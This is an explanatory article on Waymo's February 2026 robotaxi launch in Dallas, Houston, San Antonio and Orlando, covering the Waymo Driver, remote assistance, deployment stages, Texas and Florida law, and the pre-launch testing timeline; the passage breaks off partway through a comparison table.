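# Waymo's February 2026 robotaxi launch in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando

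## Waymo and the stages by which it opens a city

Waymo, the self-driving car company of Google's parent, Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. On 24 February 2026 it began offering rides to the public in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Orlando in Florida. It had never before opened more than one city in a day. Before opening a city to the public, Waymo maps the streets, tests its cars with an employee at the wheel, and then runs them for some weeks with nobody at the wheel.

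In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo, with a handful of Toyota Priuses and the goal of driving ten 100-mile routes without interruption, according to the company history in Waymo's *Our mission is to be the world's most trusted driver*. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Alphabet made the project a separate company in 2016.

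### What the Waymo Driver does on a trip

For the rider, a Waymo trip is much like one with Uber or Lyft. According to Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024), a passenger requests the car on a phone and pays a base fee plus a charge for time and distance. The ride must begin and end inside the service area, which Waymo has mapped.

Waymo calls its whole self-driving system, including the sensors, computer and software, the Waymo Driver. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Cameras pick up what lidar cannot, such as the color of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Microphones pick up sirens.

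Waymo describes four steps from there. The software first determines the car's exact position by matching live sensor data against a detailed map of lane markers, curbs, stop signs and crosswalks. GPS alone would not be enough because the signal can drop out. The software then identifies what is around the car, predicts several paths that each pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle might take, and plans a speed, lane and trajectory accordingly. A second computer runs in the background and can stop the car if the first one fails, and the steering and brakes also have backups.

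Engineers have long disagreed about whether a self-driving car should need a map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input alongside the sensors, a record of how the street normally looks. The onboard computer can then use more of its processing power on whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Two AI components feed the predictions and plans. One combines the sensor data and is fast enough for split-second reactions. The other is a slower vision-language model, which interprets images using knowledge learned from text and handles unusual situations. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The sensor data show room to pass, but the vision-language model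 provides a reason to turn around. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate validation layer then checks each planned trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail.

Waymo numbers its hardware by generation. Chrysler Pacifica minivans with the fourth generation carried the first driverless passengers in Phoenix. The fifth is fitted to the Jaguar I-PACE and has 29 cameras and five lidars. The sixth has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, which is 42% fewer sensors in total by Electrek's count. Waymo designed it to be cheaper and to fit more than one vehicle, including the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5. When Waymo (2026) announced on 12 February 2026 that the sixth generation would start operating without a driver, only employees and their guests could ride in it. Public trips in the Ojai began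 on 28 May, so the cars that picked up the first public riders in the four new cities in February must have been fifth-generation ones.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

When the software cannot interpret a scene with confidence, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person who can view the car's exterior camera feeds and a 3D reconstruction of the scene. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual arrangement, where the agent identifies which lane they close. An agent can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software keeps driving while it waits, and it can reject the advice.

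Agents do not steer, brake or accelerate, according to Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The one partial exception is for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the way. Waymo wrote that nobody had yet used this tool outside training.

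According to the same letter, about 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The most senior group, the Event Response Team, handles collisions and dealings with police and is based entirely in the United States. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock provides about 11,800 working hours a week. Waymo was giving 400,000 rides a week, so less than two minutes of agent time was available per ride on average, too little for agents to be driving the cars remotely.

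Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that its software resolves the vast majority of the cars' requests before an agent answers. Markey also objected that Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local driver's licenses rather than American ones, and that their connection is slower, with a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the American centers. Waymo replied that the delay would matter a great deal for remote driving but matters much less for advice, because the car keeps reacting to the road in the meantime.

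In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman disputes the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. The engineering body SAE grades automation by level. At Level 2 a human must supervise the car, and at Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions. Koopman suggests that a Waymo might properly count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it is requesting help. However, a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's practice met an industry definition of remote assistance as opposed to remote driving. The agents are not drivers in the ordinary sense, but their advice can determine what a car does next. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that one Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it wrong information,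 which the software could have rejected.

Waymo tells its riders that when advice is not enough, the car stops and the company sends a roadside crew, one of whom gets into the driver's seat. Police can also get in and move the car. Axios reported in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) that an officer at the scene of a shooting in Austin in March 2026 got into a Waymo and, while in contact with the company's staff, took nearly a minute to switch off the self-driving system and move the car into a parking garage.

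### The six stages

Waymo starts on a new city by having people manually drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while lidar records the surroundings. Staff then turn the recordings into a map with speed limits, lane lines and traffic signals, and test it before any other car uses it (Waymo, 2020). The software uses this map as its reference for everything that follows.

Next the software drives with a safety driver behind the wheel, a trained employee who can take over and whom Waymo calls an "autonomous specialist". Waymo checks whether the system drives as well in the new city as it does in places where its performance is already proven. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares performance with a baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary, and it finds fewer peculiarities with each new city.

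In the third stage, the car drives with no safety driver and no passengers. "Fully autonomous" means driving with nobody behind the wheel, whether or not there are passengers. Waymo's reason for this stage is that a human at the wheel can smooth over awkward situations without noticing, so some problems appear only once the system drives alone.

Waymo's first passengers in a city are its employees. At this stage the company is working on the ride as well as the driving, and says it wants to "refine the rider experience". The third and fourth stages can overlap. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon remove safety drivers from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that the driverless cars would at first be for employees.

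In the fifth stage, Waymo admits members of the public by invitation. People download the app, join what Waymo calls the interest list and wait. Waymo limits access mostly to manage supply. In San Francisco, it explained that it was adding riders gradually so that those with access would get a reliable service (Waymo, 2023). In Los Angeles, the waiting list grew to more than 300,000 names. In the last stage, anyone with the app can hail a car.

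Waymo now normally removes the safety driver before the first passenger gets in, but this order is fairly new. In Phoenix, members of the public rode with a safety driver well before Waymo ran cars without one. In 2020, only 5–10% of its rides there were driverless, and the passengers on those had signed non-disclosure agreements. Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) still described a plan to begin in downtown Phoenix with employees riding with a safety driver.

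Waymo itself decides when to move from one stage to the next. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), a paper on the company's internal process, commits it to entering new environments only when its own methods "support a determination of readiness". The test is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Waymo also applies to new software releases. Waymo has published its acceptance criteria, but outsiders have no part in judging whether it has met them in a given city. The company says that expert judgment and internal governance supplement the measurements.

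States can change that. When Waymo wanted to carry riders across a larger territory in California, it had to ask the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had to approve the territory itself.

Removing the safety driver is the decision that matters most for other people on the road. Waymo does this before any public launch, usually with much less publicity. The later stages mainly change who can ride and how many cars are in service.

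### The cities before February 2026

Waymo was already carrying the public in six metropolitan areas. Their "opening dates" do not all refer to the same stage.

| Metropolitan area | Date | What began | How riders booked in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 8 October 2020 | Driverless rides for the general public | Waymo app |
| San Francisco | 25 June 2024 | Open to all | Waymo app |
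| Los Angeles | 12 November 2024 | Open to all | Waymo app |
| Austin | 4 March 2025 | Public rides | Uber app |
| Atlanta | 24 June 2025 | Public rides | Uber app |
| Miami | 22 January 2026 | Public rides by invitation | Waymo app |

The Phoenix date comes from Waymo (2020), when the company gave existing customers access first and newcomers over the following weeks. The process took far longer in San Francisco, where some members of the public were riding without a driver in 2022, two years before Waymo ended the waiting list. In Los Angeles the process took eight months, as Liedtke (2024) reported for the Associated Press. In Miami, Waymo sent out its first cars without a safety driver in November 2025, admitted invited riders about two months later, and had opened the service to everyone by mid-April 2026.

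Austin and Atlanta work differently because Waymo entered them in partnership with Uber. *Uber and Waymo launch driverless ride service in Austin* (Liedtke, 2025) covered the first launch, and Uber's head of autonomous mobility announced the second in *Atlanta* (Maredia, 2025). Riders in both cities cannot summon a Waymo through Waymo's own app and must use Uber's, which may match them with a driverless car.

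Sources give different numbers of Waymo "cities" for February 2026. Early that month Waymo cited six metropolitan areas, and ten days later it said it had driven in "10+ major cities", although it had opened nowhere new in between. The public could ride in the six areas. The larger figure presumably also includes places where the cars were driving without public passengers.

One entry can also cover several municipalities, which adds to the confusion. Waymo says its San Francisco service also reaches Daly City, South San Francisco, San Bruno, Millbrae and Burlingame. Waymo sometimes describes the stages loosely too. In July 2026 it referred to more than ten cities where anyone could download an app and hail a car, while it was still admitting riders by invitation in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

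The most consistent way to measure Waymo's expansion is to count the metropolitan areas where the public can ride. That count rose from six to ten on 24 February. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* and Liedtke (2026), *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*, both give the total as ten. Waymo added Nashville in April, then Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14, as Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* reported later in the year.

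Three weeks before the four-city launch, Waymo announced in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) that it had raised $16 billion to fund this growth, at a valuation of $126 billion, and was looking to expand to more than 20 further cities. Alphabet remained the majority investor. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's share of the new money at $13 billion, which Waymo did not confirm.

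## State law in Texas and Florida, and what cities may decide

Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando had no legal power to refuse Waymo's launch. Texas and Florida both allow self-driving cars on public roads with nobody inside, and both bar local governments from adding their own rules, a restriction known as preemption. Waymo also did not need a state permit for driverless cars on launch day. Texas had passed a law requiring one, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026.

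### Texas since 2017

The Texas rules began with Senate Bill 2205 of 2017, which passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 137 to 1. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, as the bill is formally titled, set five conditions for a car driving itself on a highway. The car had to:

- be capable of obeying traffic law;
- carry a recording device;
- comply with federal law and federal vehicle safety standards;
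- have a valid registration and title;
- have as much liability insurance as state law requires of other cars.

The act created no permit or application process, so nobody checked these conditions in advance, and a company that believed its cars qualified could start driving them. If a car broke a traffic law, the act treated the owner of the automated driving system, in this case Waymo, as the operator, whether or not the owner was in the car. The act also counted the system as licensed, so nobody needed a driver's license.

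Under the clause on local government, a political subdivision, which in Texas can be a city, a county or a school district, "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" related to the operation of an automated vehicle. A franchise is a license that cities have traditionally granted to taxi companies, often with conditions on fares or the number of cabs. The clause also applied to state agencies, so the Department of Motor Vehicles could not write its own safety rules for the cars.

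Lawmakers amended the subchapter in 2021 but kept the ban, which still appears in Justia's *Exclusive Regulation of the Operation of Automated Motor Vehicles* (2023). According to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Current Texas laws*, House Bill 3026 of that year exempted vehicles designed to be driven only by software from equipment rules meant for human drivers. The exemption matters for cars without steering wheels, but it made little difference to the Jaguars Waymo used for the launch, which have them.

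### Florida since 2019

Florida had allowed self-driving cars for some years, but only with a licensed person as the operator. House Bill 311 removed that requirement in 2019. The House passed it 110 to 0, and Governor Ron DeSantis signed it on 13 June at a test track in Auburndale, between Orlando and Tampa. The law took effect on 1 July.

Florida's main provisions are in section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes (Florida Senate, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing*, 2024). A fully autonomous vehicle may operate whether or not a person is inside, and the driving system counts as the operator. A separate section requires the vehicle to meet federal standards, be capable of obeying traffic law, and be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if the system fails, for example by stopping and switching on its hazard lights (Florida Senate, *Autonomous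 vehicles*, 2024). A robotaxi must also have at least $1 million of primary insurance cover while it is working (Florida House of Representatives, *House of Representatives Staff Analysis*). Neither section requires a company to apply for permission before it starts operating.

Florida's ban on local rules is more detailed than Texas's. It bars cities and counties from taxing autonomous vehicles or their operators, charging them fees, applying taxi-style rules to them or setting any other requirements for them. Airports and seaports, however, may charge reasonable fees in line with what they charge similar companies, and may decide where the cars wait and pick up passengers. Robotaxis also still owe any tax or fee that applies to ordinary vehicles, according to the House analysis.

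Florida law lets a person outside the car supervise or perform part of the driving through a "teleoperation system," but that person must be in the United States and hold an American driver's license. Waymo says its software does all the driving, in which case it does not need this provision. If a court or regulator decided that the remote agents' advice counted as performing part of the driving, Waymo's agents in the Philippines would not qualify to give it in Orlando.

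Florida has not changed these rules since 2019, although legislators tried to during the session under way when Waymo launched. The Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026), a bill by Representative Nixon, would have required a licensed person on board for certain activities, but it died in its first subcommittee on 13 March 2026. The Florida Senate's *SB 1258*, by Senator Davis, would have required one for deliveries of commercial goods to homes and businesses, and it also failed. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), Senate Bill 1220 would have made it a second-degree felony to shoot into an autonomous vehicle, even an empty one, and a third-degree felony to deliberately do more than $200 of damage to one. That bill got much further, but it also died on 13 March, without the two chambers agreeing on a final text.

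### Senate Bill 2807: Texas adds an authorization

Texas previously had no application and now has a fairly simple one. Senate Bill 2807 began as a trucking bill. Its stated purpose was to remove an obstacle to safety technology at trucking companies that use independent contractors, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The provisions on automated vehicles appear in a House amendment on third reading, the last stage before the chamber's final vote. The House passed the bill 96 to 42 on 28 May 2025, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 1 two days later. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June.

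Forty-two members voted against the act, compared with one in 2017. It is hard to know what they objected to, because the act also limits when a trucking company's use of safety technology can count as evidence that a contractor is really an employee.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company to apply to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) for authorization if it carries goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. Private owners do not need authorization to use their own cars for personal trips. A company that sells rides through an app also counts as a transportation network company, the legal category for Uber and Lyft, and must follow the rules for that category.

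The application must include contact details, a description of the vehicles and a written statement about them. The statement covers the five conditions from 2017 and a sixth, that the car can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. The company does not have to submit crash data or pass a road test. If the paperwork is complete, the department "shall approve the application". According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, there is no fee. An authorization does not expire, but the company must report any material change in its information within 30 days.

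The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, a plan for emergency crews. The plan has to explain:

- how to reach a support specialist, who must be available whenever the car is operating;
- how to move the car off the road and tow it safely;
- how to tell whether the car is driving itself;
- any other hazard that crews ought to know about.

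The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page includes plans from Waymo and other companies. The act requires a company to provide the plan, but neither the state police nor a city fire department has to approve it.

The act also made the driving system the operator, as in Florida. But police issue any traffic ticket to the company that holds the authorization, so in practice Waymo is still responsible.

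The change to the clause on regulation matters more for the cities. The Legislature now lets state agencies regulate automated vehicles, provided that the agencies do not discriminate against them, but it kept the ban on local regulation.

#### When the requirement took effect

The act took effect on 1 September 2025, but nobody had to comply until 90 days after the state's new rules came into force. It required the two agencies to adopt those rules by 1 December 2025. The last of them took effect on 27 February 2026, three days after Waymo's launch, which made 28 May the compliance date. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) confirms that date.

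Waymo could have launched in February without an authorization even if the rules had not been delayed and had taken effect on 1 December, because the requirement would have applied only from 1 March.

Since 28 May, carrying passengers commercially in a driverless vehicle without an authorization has been a Class B misdemeanor in Texas, and each day counts as a separate offense.

#### How the state can suspend a company

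TxDMV can act on safety grounds only if a vehicle is not in safe operating condition and its operation endangers the public. Under the act, operation endangers the public only if it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. TxDMV's handout for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), defines this as death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or the long-term loss of a bodily function. The department tells the public that it is unlikely to act on complaints about anything less. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for ten minutes would probably not qualify, unless it was holding up something like an ambulance.

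The procedure then has several steps:

1. The department sends the company a notice with its evidence and sets a reasonable period for correcting the problem. It can extend the period if the company asks.
2. The company corrects the problem and certifies how it did so. If it does this in time, the matter ends there.
3. If it does not, the department must issue the decision it described in the notice, which can be a suspension, a revocation, a cancellation or a restriction. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has 10 days to complete it.
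4. The decision takes effect only when it becomes final. The company then has another 10 days to ask for a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings, an independent tribunal. If the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

The department cannot act faster on a safety problem, because the act makes this procedure the only one available. It can suspend a company immediately only for paperwork failures, such as failing to send an updated document. This seems backwards, since the more dangerous failing gets the slower response. Police can still deal with an individual car on the road, and federal regulators have their own powers over vehicle defects.

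California's regulators have more authority to act. In November 2026 Waymo temporarily stopped driving on freeways after the state imposed new restrictions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

### Waymo's authorization

TxDMV announced on 21 April 2026 that it was accepting applications for authorization (*Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles*). Waymo received its authorization on 5 May, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, which republishes the department's records. By then Waymo had been carrying the public in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio for ten weeks, and in Austin for more than a year.

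The record lists no conditions or restrictions. The act leaves little room for them at this stage because the department must approve a complete application, so any restriction would have to come later, through the enforcement procedure. As of 1 September, the record also listed no closed complaints against Waymo, though open complaints would not have appeared there.

The new system made the size of each company's fleet public. On the day the requirement took effect, Waymo had 577 vehicles on the Texas register and Tesla had 42, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). By 1 September Waymo's total had risen to 736. These figures cover the whole state, including Austin, and are not broken down by city.

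### What cities still control

When Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025, the city had little power over it. Later that year, in a report on the new state law, Austin Monitor noted that the 2017 act ruled out any local laws on autonomous vehicles. Lewis Leff, an assistant director in the city's transportation department, told the Monitor that the industry was only beginning to emerge.

Cities do have some influence through property they own, especially airports. Florida's statute contains an explicit exception for this. The Texas acts have no such exception, but a city that runs an airport also owns the terminal roads, so a company that wants to pick up passengers at the door has good reason to reach an agreement with it.

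A driverless car must obey the same signs and signals as any other vehicle, so a city can still close a street, mark out a loading zone or ban stopping outside a school. It presumably cannot write a rule that applies only to robotaxis. If Waymos kept stopping in a bus lane, the city could enforce the ordinary ban on stopping there, but it could not require Waymo to get a permit for that street.

Local police keep their authority over traffic. In Texas, they can ticket Waymo, look up whether a car has an authorization, and send the state a complaint if they think somebody could be seriously hurt. Police and fire departments also decide how to train their crews to handle a stopped robotaxi. Waymo writes a plan for them describing how its cars work, but the city decides who goes to the scene and what they do.

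Beyond that, cities can only use persuasion. They can ask Waymo to avoid a street during an event, publish their own records of incidents, or complain to state and federal regulators. Waymo has some reason to listen, since it needs airport access and police cooperation, but it can refuse. Texas may have given cities another way to raise concerns in February 2026, when TxDMV adopted a rule creating an advisory committee on automated vehicles (*Adoption of Revision to Subchapter D. Advisory Committees*, 2026). The committee can make recommendations but has no power over companies.

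New York shows how much state law matters. New York law did not yet allow a driverless taxi service, and Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) notes that Waymo opened in Texas just after a setback in that state.

### The argument over local control

Supporters of statewide rules in Texas argued in 2017 that developers needed regulatory certainty before they would test cars on the state's roads, according to the House Research Organization, which analyzes bills for members of the Texas House. Florida's legislature similarly stated in statute that it wanted uniform laws throughout the state.

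One practical reason for uniform rules is that robotaxi service areas often cross city limits. Waymo's San Francisco service reaches five neighboring municipalities. If each city could set its own permit conditions or hours of operation, a passenger might be able to ride to a restaurant but not home again. A single small city in the middle of a service area could also hold up the whole service.

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis made an economic argument for the law, saying he wanted companies testing autonomous vehicles to move to the state, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *New Florida law lets autonomous vehicles drive without humans* (2019). The House analysis also predicted that the law could encourage private investment.

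Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, quoted in ABC13's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, said the data increasingly show that advanced autonomous vehicles reduce crashes and prevent serious injuries. If that is right, a city that delays them will have more people hurt on its roads. But Cruz was calling for action by Congress, and his argument supports quick deployment more than it supports giving the decision to any particular level of government. It also depends on whether Waymo's record in the cities where it launched earlier carries over to new ones.

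The case for local control comes mainly from city officials, who argue that local employees deal with the problems. When a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine or passes a school bus, it affects people who work for the city or the school district. They also know things that a state agency may not, such as which underpass floods or which street fills with pedestrians after a game. Yet they have no say in when the cars arrive, how many there are or where they go. In Texas, the state agency with some power over robotaxis cannot use it until somebody has been seriously hurt or is likely to be.

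This last objection is strong, but it is about how little the state does. A state can keep the decision for itself and still supervise companies closely, as California does. Texas could require crash reports, let TxDMV act on repeated obstruction, or make companies respond to a city's complaints within a fixed time, without letting each city write its own rules. These measures would meet most of the practical concerns and keep the benefits of uniform rules, but they would not satisfy people who think residents should be able to decide whether they want robotaxis at all.

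Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. It is unclear from this finding which level of government they would trust to set the standards.

A 2023 Texas law, which its opponents call the "Death Star", limits local rules in many other areas. Fechter (2026), in *Some Texas lawmakers want to beef up the 'Death Star' law*, reported in June that some Republicans in the state House wanted to restrict cities further by giving the attorney general more power to sue them and impose financial penalties.

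Their prospects may have changed since then. The Texas Legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years and had not amended the 2025 act by December 2026. Members began filing bills for the next session on 9 November. According to Dallas Voice's *First day of pre-filing in the Texas House* (2026), the new Legislature will convene in January 2027 under Democratic control.

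## Mapping and testing in the four cities, 2025 to February 2026

Waymo began test drives in Houston and San Antonio in late May 2025, about nine months before it opened the service to the public. Testing in Dallas and Orlando began at about the same time or a little earlier. An employee sat at the wheel until December. For the last eleven or twelve weeks before the launch, the cars drove with nobody at the wheel and carried only Waymo staff.

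### The first trips and the launch plans

Waymo's first visits were what it calls road trips, which did not commit it to opening a service. Waymo (2023) said the trips were meant to take its software to regions where driving culture and conditions differ from those in its regular areas. In February 2025 Waymo said it wanted to test in at least ten new cities that year, according to Human Progress' *Waymo self-driving taxis heading to Houston, Orlando, San Antonio*. By late May it had begun test runs in Dallas, San Diego, Las Vegas, New Orleans, Nashville and Boston. On 27 May it added Houston, San Antonio and Orlando.

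Waymo sent about ten cars to Houston. They covered three interstate highways and neighborhoods such as Midtown, Norhill and Greenway, according to GovTech's *Houston 'Road Trip' Will Test Waymo Driverless Cars*. Employees were to drive manually at first and then sit at the wheel while the software drove. Waymo had already tested self-driving trucks on one of the highways, I-45, before deciding to concentrate on taxis.

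The Houston trip was supposed to end at the end of the summer. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had "no plans to share" about a service in the city, according to Axios' *Waymo begins testing robotaxis in Houston* (2025). Mayor John Whitmire's office told Axios that Waymo had not warned it about the testing, although city departments and emergency crews had been briefed on how to deal with autonomous vehicles.

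Waymo's arrival date in Orlando is less clear. Channel 9 Eyewitness News' *Orlando's self-driving future* puts the arrival in March 2025, two months before the company announced it. A photograph in ClickOrlando's *Self-driving cars coming to Orlando* (2025) shows a car on Edgewater Drive on 26 June. Channel 9 reported that by November Waymo had driven nearly every road in the tourism district to map its signs and traffic patterns.

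Dallas was the first of the four cities to get a launch plan. On Sunday 27 July, a reporter noticed what looked like a robotaxi in the Deep Ellum district (Dallas Innovates, *Waymo To Launch Robotaxi Service in Dallas Next Year*). The next day, Waymo said it would open in Dallas in 2026 (News4JAX, *Waymo plans to dispatch robotaxis in Dallas next year*, 2025).

Waymo first committed to the other three cities on 18 November, when it announced that it would remove the safety drivers in all four "over the coming weeks" and open to riders in 2026. On the same day it began driving without safety drivers in Miami. Less than six months earlier, Waymo had said it had "no plans to share" for Houston.

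### What was new to the software

Waymo used the test drives mainly to look for local peculiarities. Electrek's *Waymo shuts down 'can't scale' argument with quick test to fully autonomous* (2025) gives the Texas U-turn as an example. Many Texas freeways have frontage roads, which run alongside them and give access to shops and side streets. A Texas U-turn is a separate lane that takes drivers from one frontage road to the one on the other side of the freeway without passing through the traffic lights.

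Frontage roads are awkward because cars come off the freeway at high speed and may cross several lanes to reach a driveway. Wide city streets in Texas create a similar problem because a car turning left must judge fast traffic across several lanes. However, Waymo had already driven in Austin, which has the same kinds of road. Waymo (2023) also mentioned road layouts that change from one neighborhood to the next when it announced testing there.

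Orlando is unusual mainly for its tens of millions of visitors each year. Many of them drive on unfamiliar roads, and a driver who has nearly missed a turn is hard to predict. ClickOrlando's *Waymo self-driving cars officially launches Orlando service. Here's what to know* also lists congestion, complex roads and unpredictable weather among the difficulties.

Heat was probably Waymo's smallest concern, because it had offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020. Ice was more of a problem, at least in Dallas, which freezes on only a few days in a typical winter and so gives a company little chance to practice there. Former state senator Jeff Brandes pointed out to GovTech that Florida is easier in this respect. Waymo can also suspend service when the roads freeze.

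All four cities get sudden downpours. Waymo said in 2023 that earlier tests in Miami, New York City and Bellevue, near Seattle, had improved its driving in heavier rain. Falling rain mostly makes it harder to see, and radar helps with that. But on a flooded road, the car has to judge how deep the water is, and it can't do that from the map or the look of the surface. San Antonio has many low-water crossings, where a road dips through a creek bed, and some of Houston's underpasses flood. The cars' weakness on flooded roads led to a recall after floods in San Antonio in April 2026.

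The timing of the tests may have contributed. In Houston and San Antonio, testing ran from the last week of May to late February, so it missed most of the spring, when Texas gets many of its worst storms. The cars had driven through the summer and autumn storms only with a safety driver aboard. When a safety driver sees water ahead and takes over to avoid it, the company has to work out what the software would have done.

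### How Waymo decides to remove the safety driver

In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo commits to the same review before entering a new area as before releasing safety-relevant software. The review covers one software version on one type of vehicle, in named places and with a fleet of a given size. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe its twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025).

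Six of the criteria deal directly with how the car drives:

- On collision avoidance, Waymo tests how the software responds when another road user creates a conflict, and compares the result with a behavioral benchmark. Its own benchmark is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.
- Waymo predicts the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with an adjusted human benchmark. The prediction combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what might have happened, for instance if a safety driver had not taken over.
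- For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, staff review notable encounters from all the other tests.
- Traffic law has its own minimum scores, plus target rates for the rules that Waymo considers most important.
- To assess the risk of severe crashes, staff look at foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone. They also track how often they are still discovering new ones.
- The software must also meet targets for stopping improperly, driving too slowly and getting stranded, which means that somebody has to fetch the car.

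The other six cover engineering hazards, cybersecurity, checks that each part meets its requirements, software bugs, the tracking of known risks, and monitoring once the cars are in service.

A named person is responsible for each method and writes a report on the proposed release. A steering committee of senior managers considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The internal Safety Board then decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues note that a single event has been enough to block a deployment in the past.

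The Safety Board's approval therefore allows the safety driver to leave. The board also sets conditions. It can exclude certain weather, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap total mileage, and divide that mileage unequally between cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities where the same software is approved for rain up to a certain intensity. If one city is wetter or has less predictable weather, the risk there is different, and the board can allow fewer miles.

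Local testing alone could not have shown that the cars were safe enough. If ten cars each drove 100 miles a day for six months, they would cover about 180,000 miles. Waymo measures collisions per million miles, and serious ones are rare, so even cars that drove worse than humans could easily have covered that distance without one. Waymo may well have used more cars later in the year, but most of the evidence of safety must still have come from other cities and from simulation. The test drives were better suited to finding surprises, such as an unusual junction or a sign the software misread.

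This is a reasonable way to enter a new city if driving there is mostly like driving elsewhere. But a few months of testing may miss something important that is rare and specific to that city.

The decision is also hard for outsiders to check. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that the industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo gave no test mileage for any of the four cities in its November and February announcements.

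CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* (November 2025) reported that TÜV SÜD, an outside firm that had audited Waymo's remote assistance, had also audited its safety case program. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough. Auditing the program is a useful test of whether Waymo has a sound way of making that argument, but it does not check the results for Houston or Orlando.

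### December 2025: the safety drivers leave

Waymo removed the safety drivers in all four cities within about ten days. Dallas came first, on 2 December, according to Blockchain.News' *Waymo Achieves Fully Autonomous Driving in Dallas*, which took the date from a post on X. Waymo announced driverless operation in Houston on Thursday, 4 December. Ashraf (2025) gives the day in *Waymo Goes Fully Driverless In Houston And Dallas*, and Asianet Newsable's version of the story (2025), under the same title, makes the date clear.

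San Antonio followed on 10 December, according to Blockchain.News' *Waymo Launches Fully Autonomous Vehicles in San Antonio*. Orlando's exact date is unclear, but it was no later than 12 December, when Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov described San Antonio and Orlando as the newest additions to its driverless cities in a post that The New Indian reproduces. The number of driverless cities had doubled to ten in a few weeks.

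CultureMap San Antonio's *San Antonio riders can now hail self-driving Waymo robotaxis* dates the first employee rides there to November, but Dolgov's post makes December more likely. The earlier date may come from the November 18 announcement, or from rides that still had a safety driver aboard.

The table compares the four cities with Miami, which opened a month earlier.

| City | First testing | Launch plan announced | Safety driver removed | First public riders | First test to first riders | Driverless period before first riders |
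|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | By May 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | At least 9 months | 84 days |
| Houston | Late May 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 9 months | 82 days |
| San Antonio | Late May 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 9 months | 76 days |
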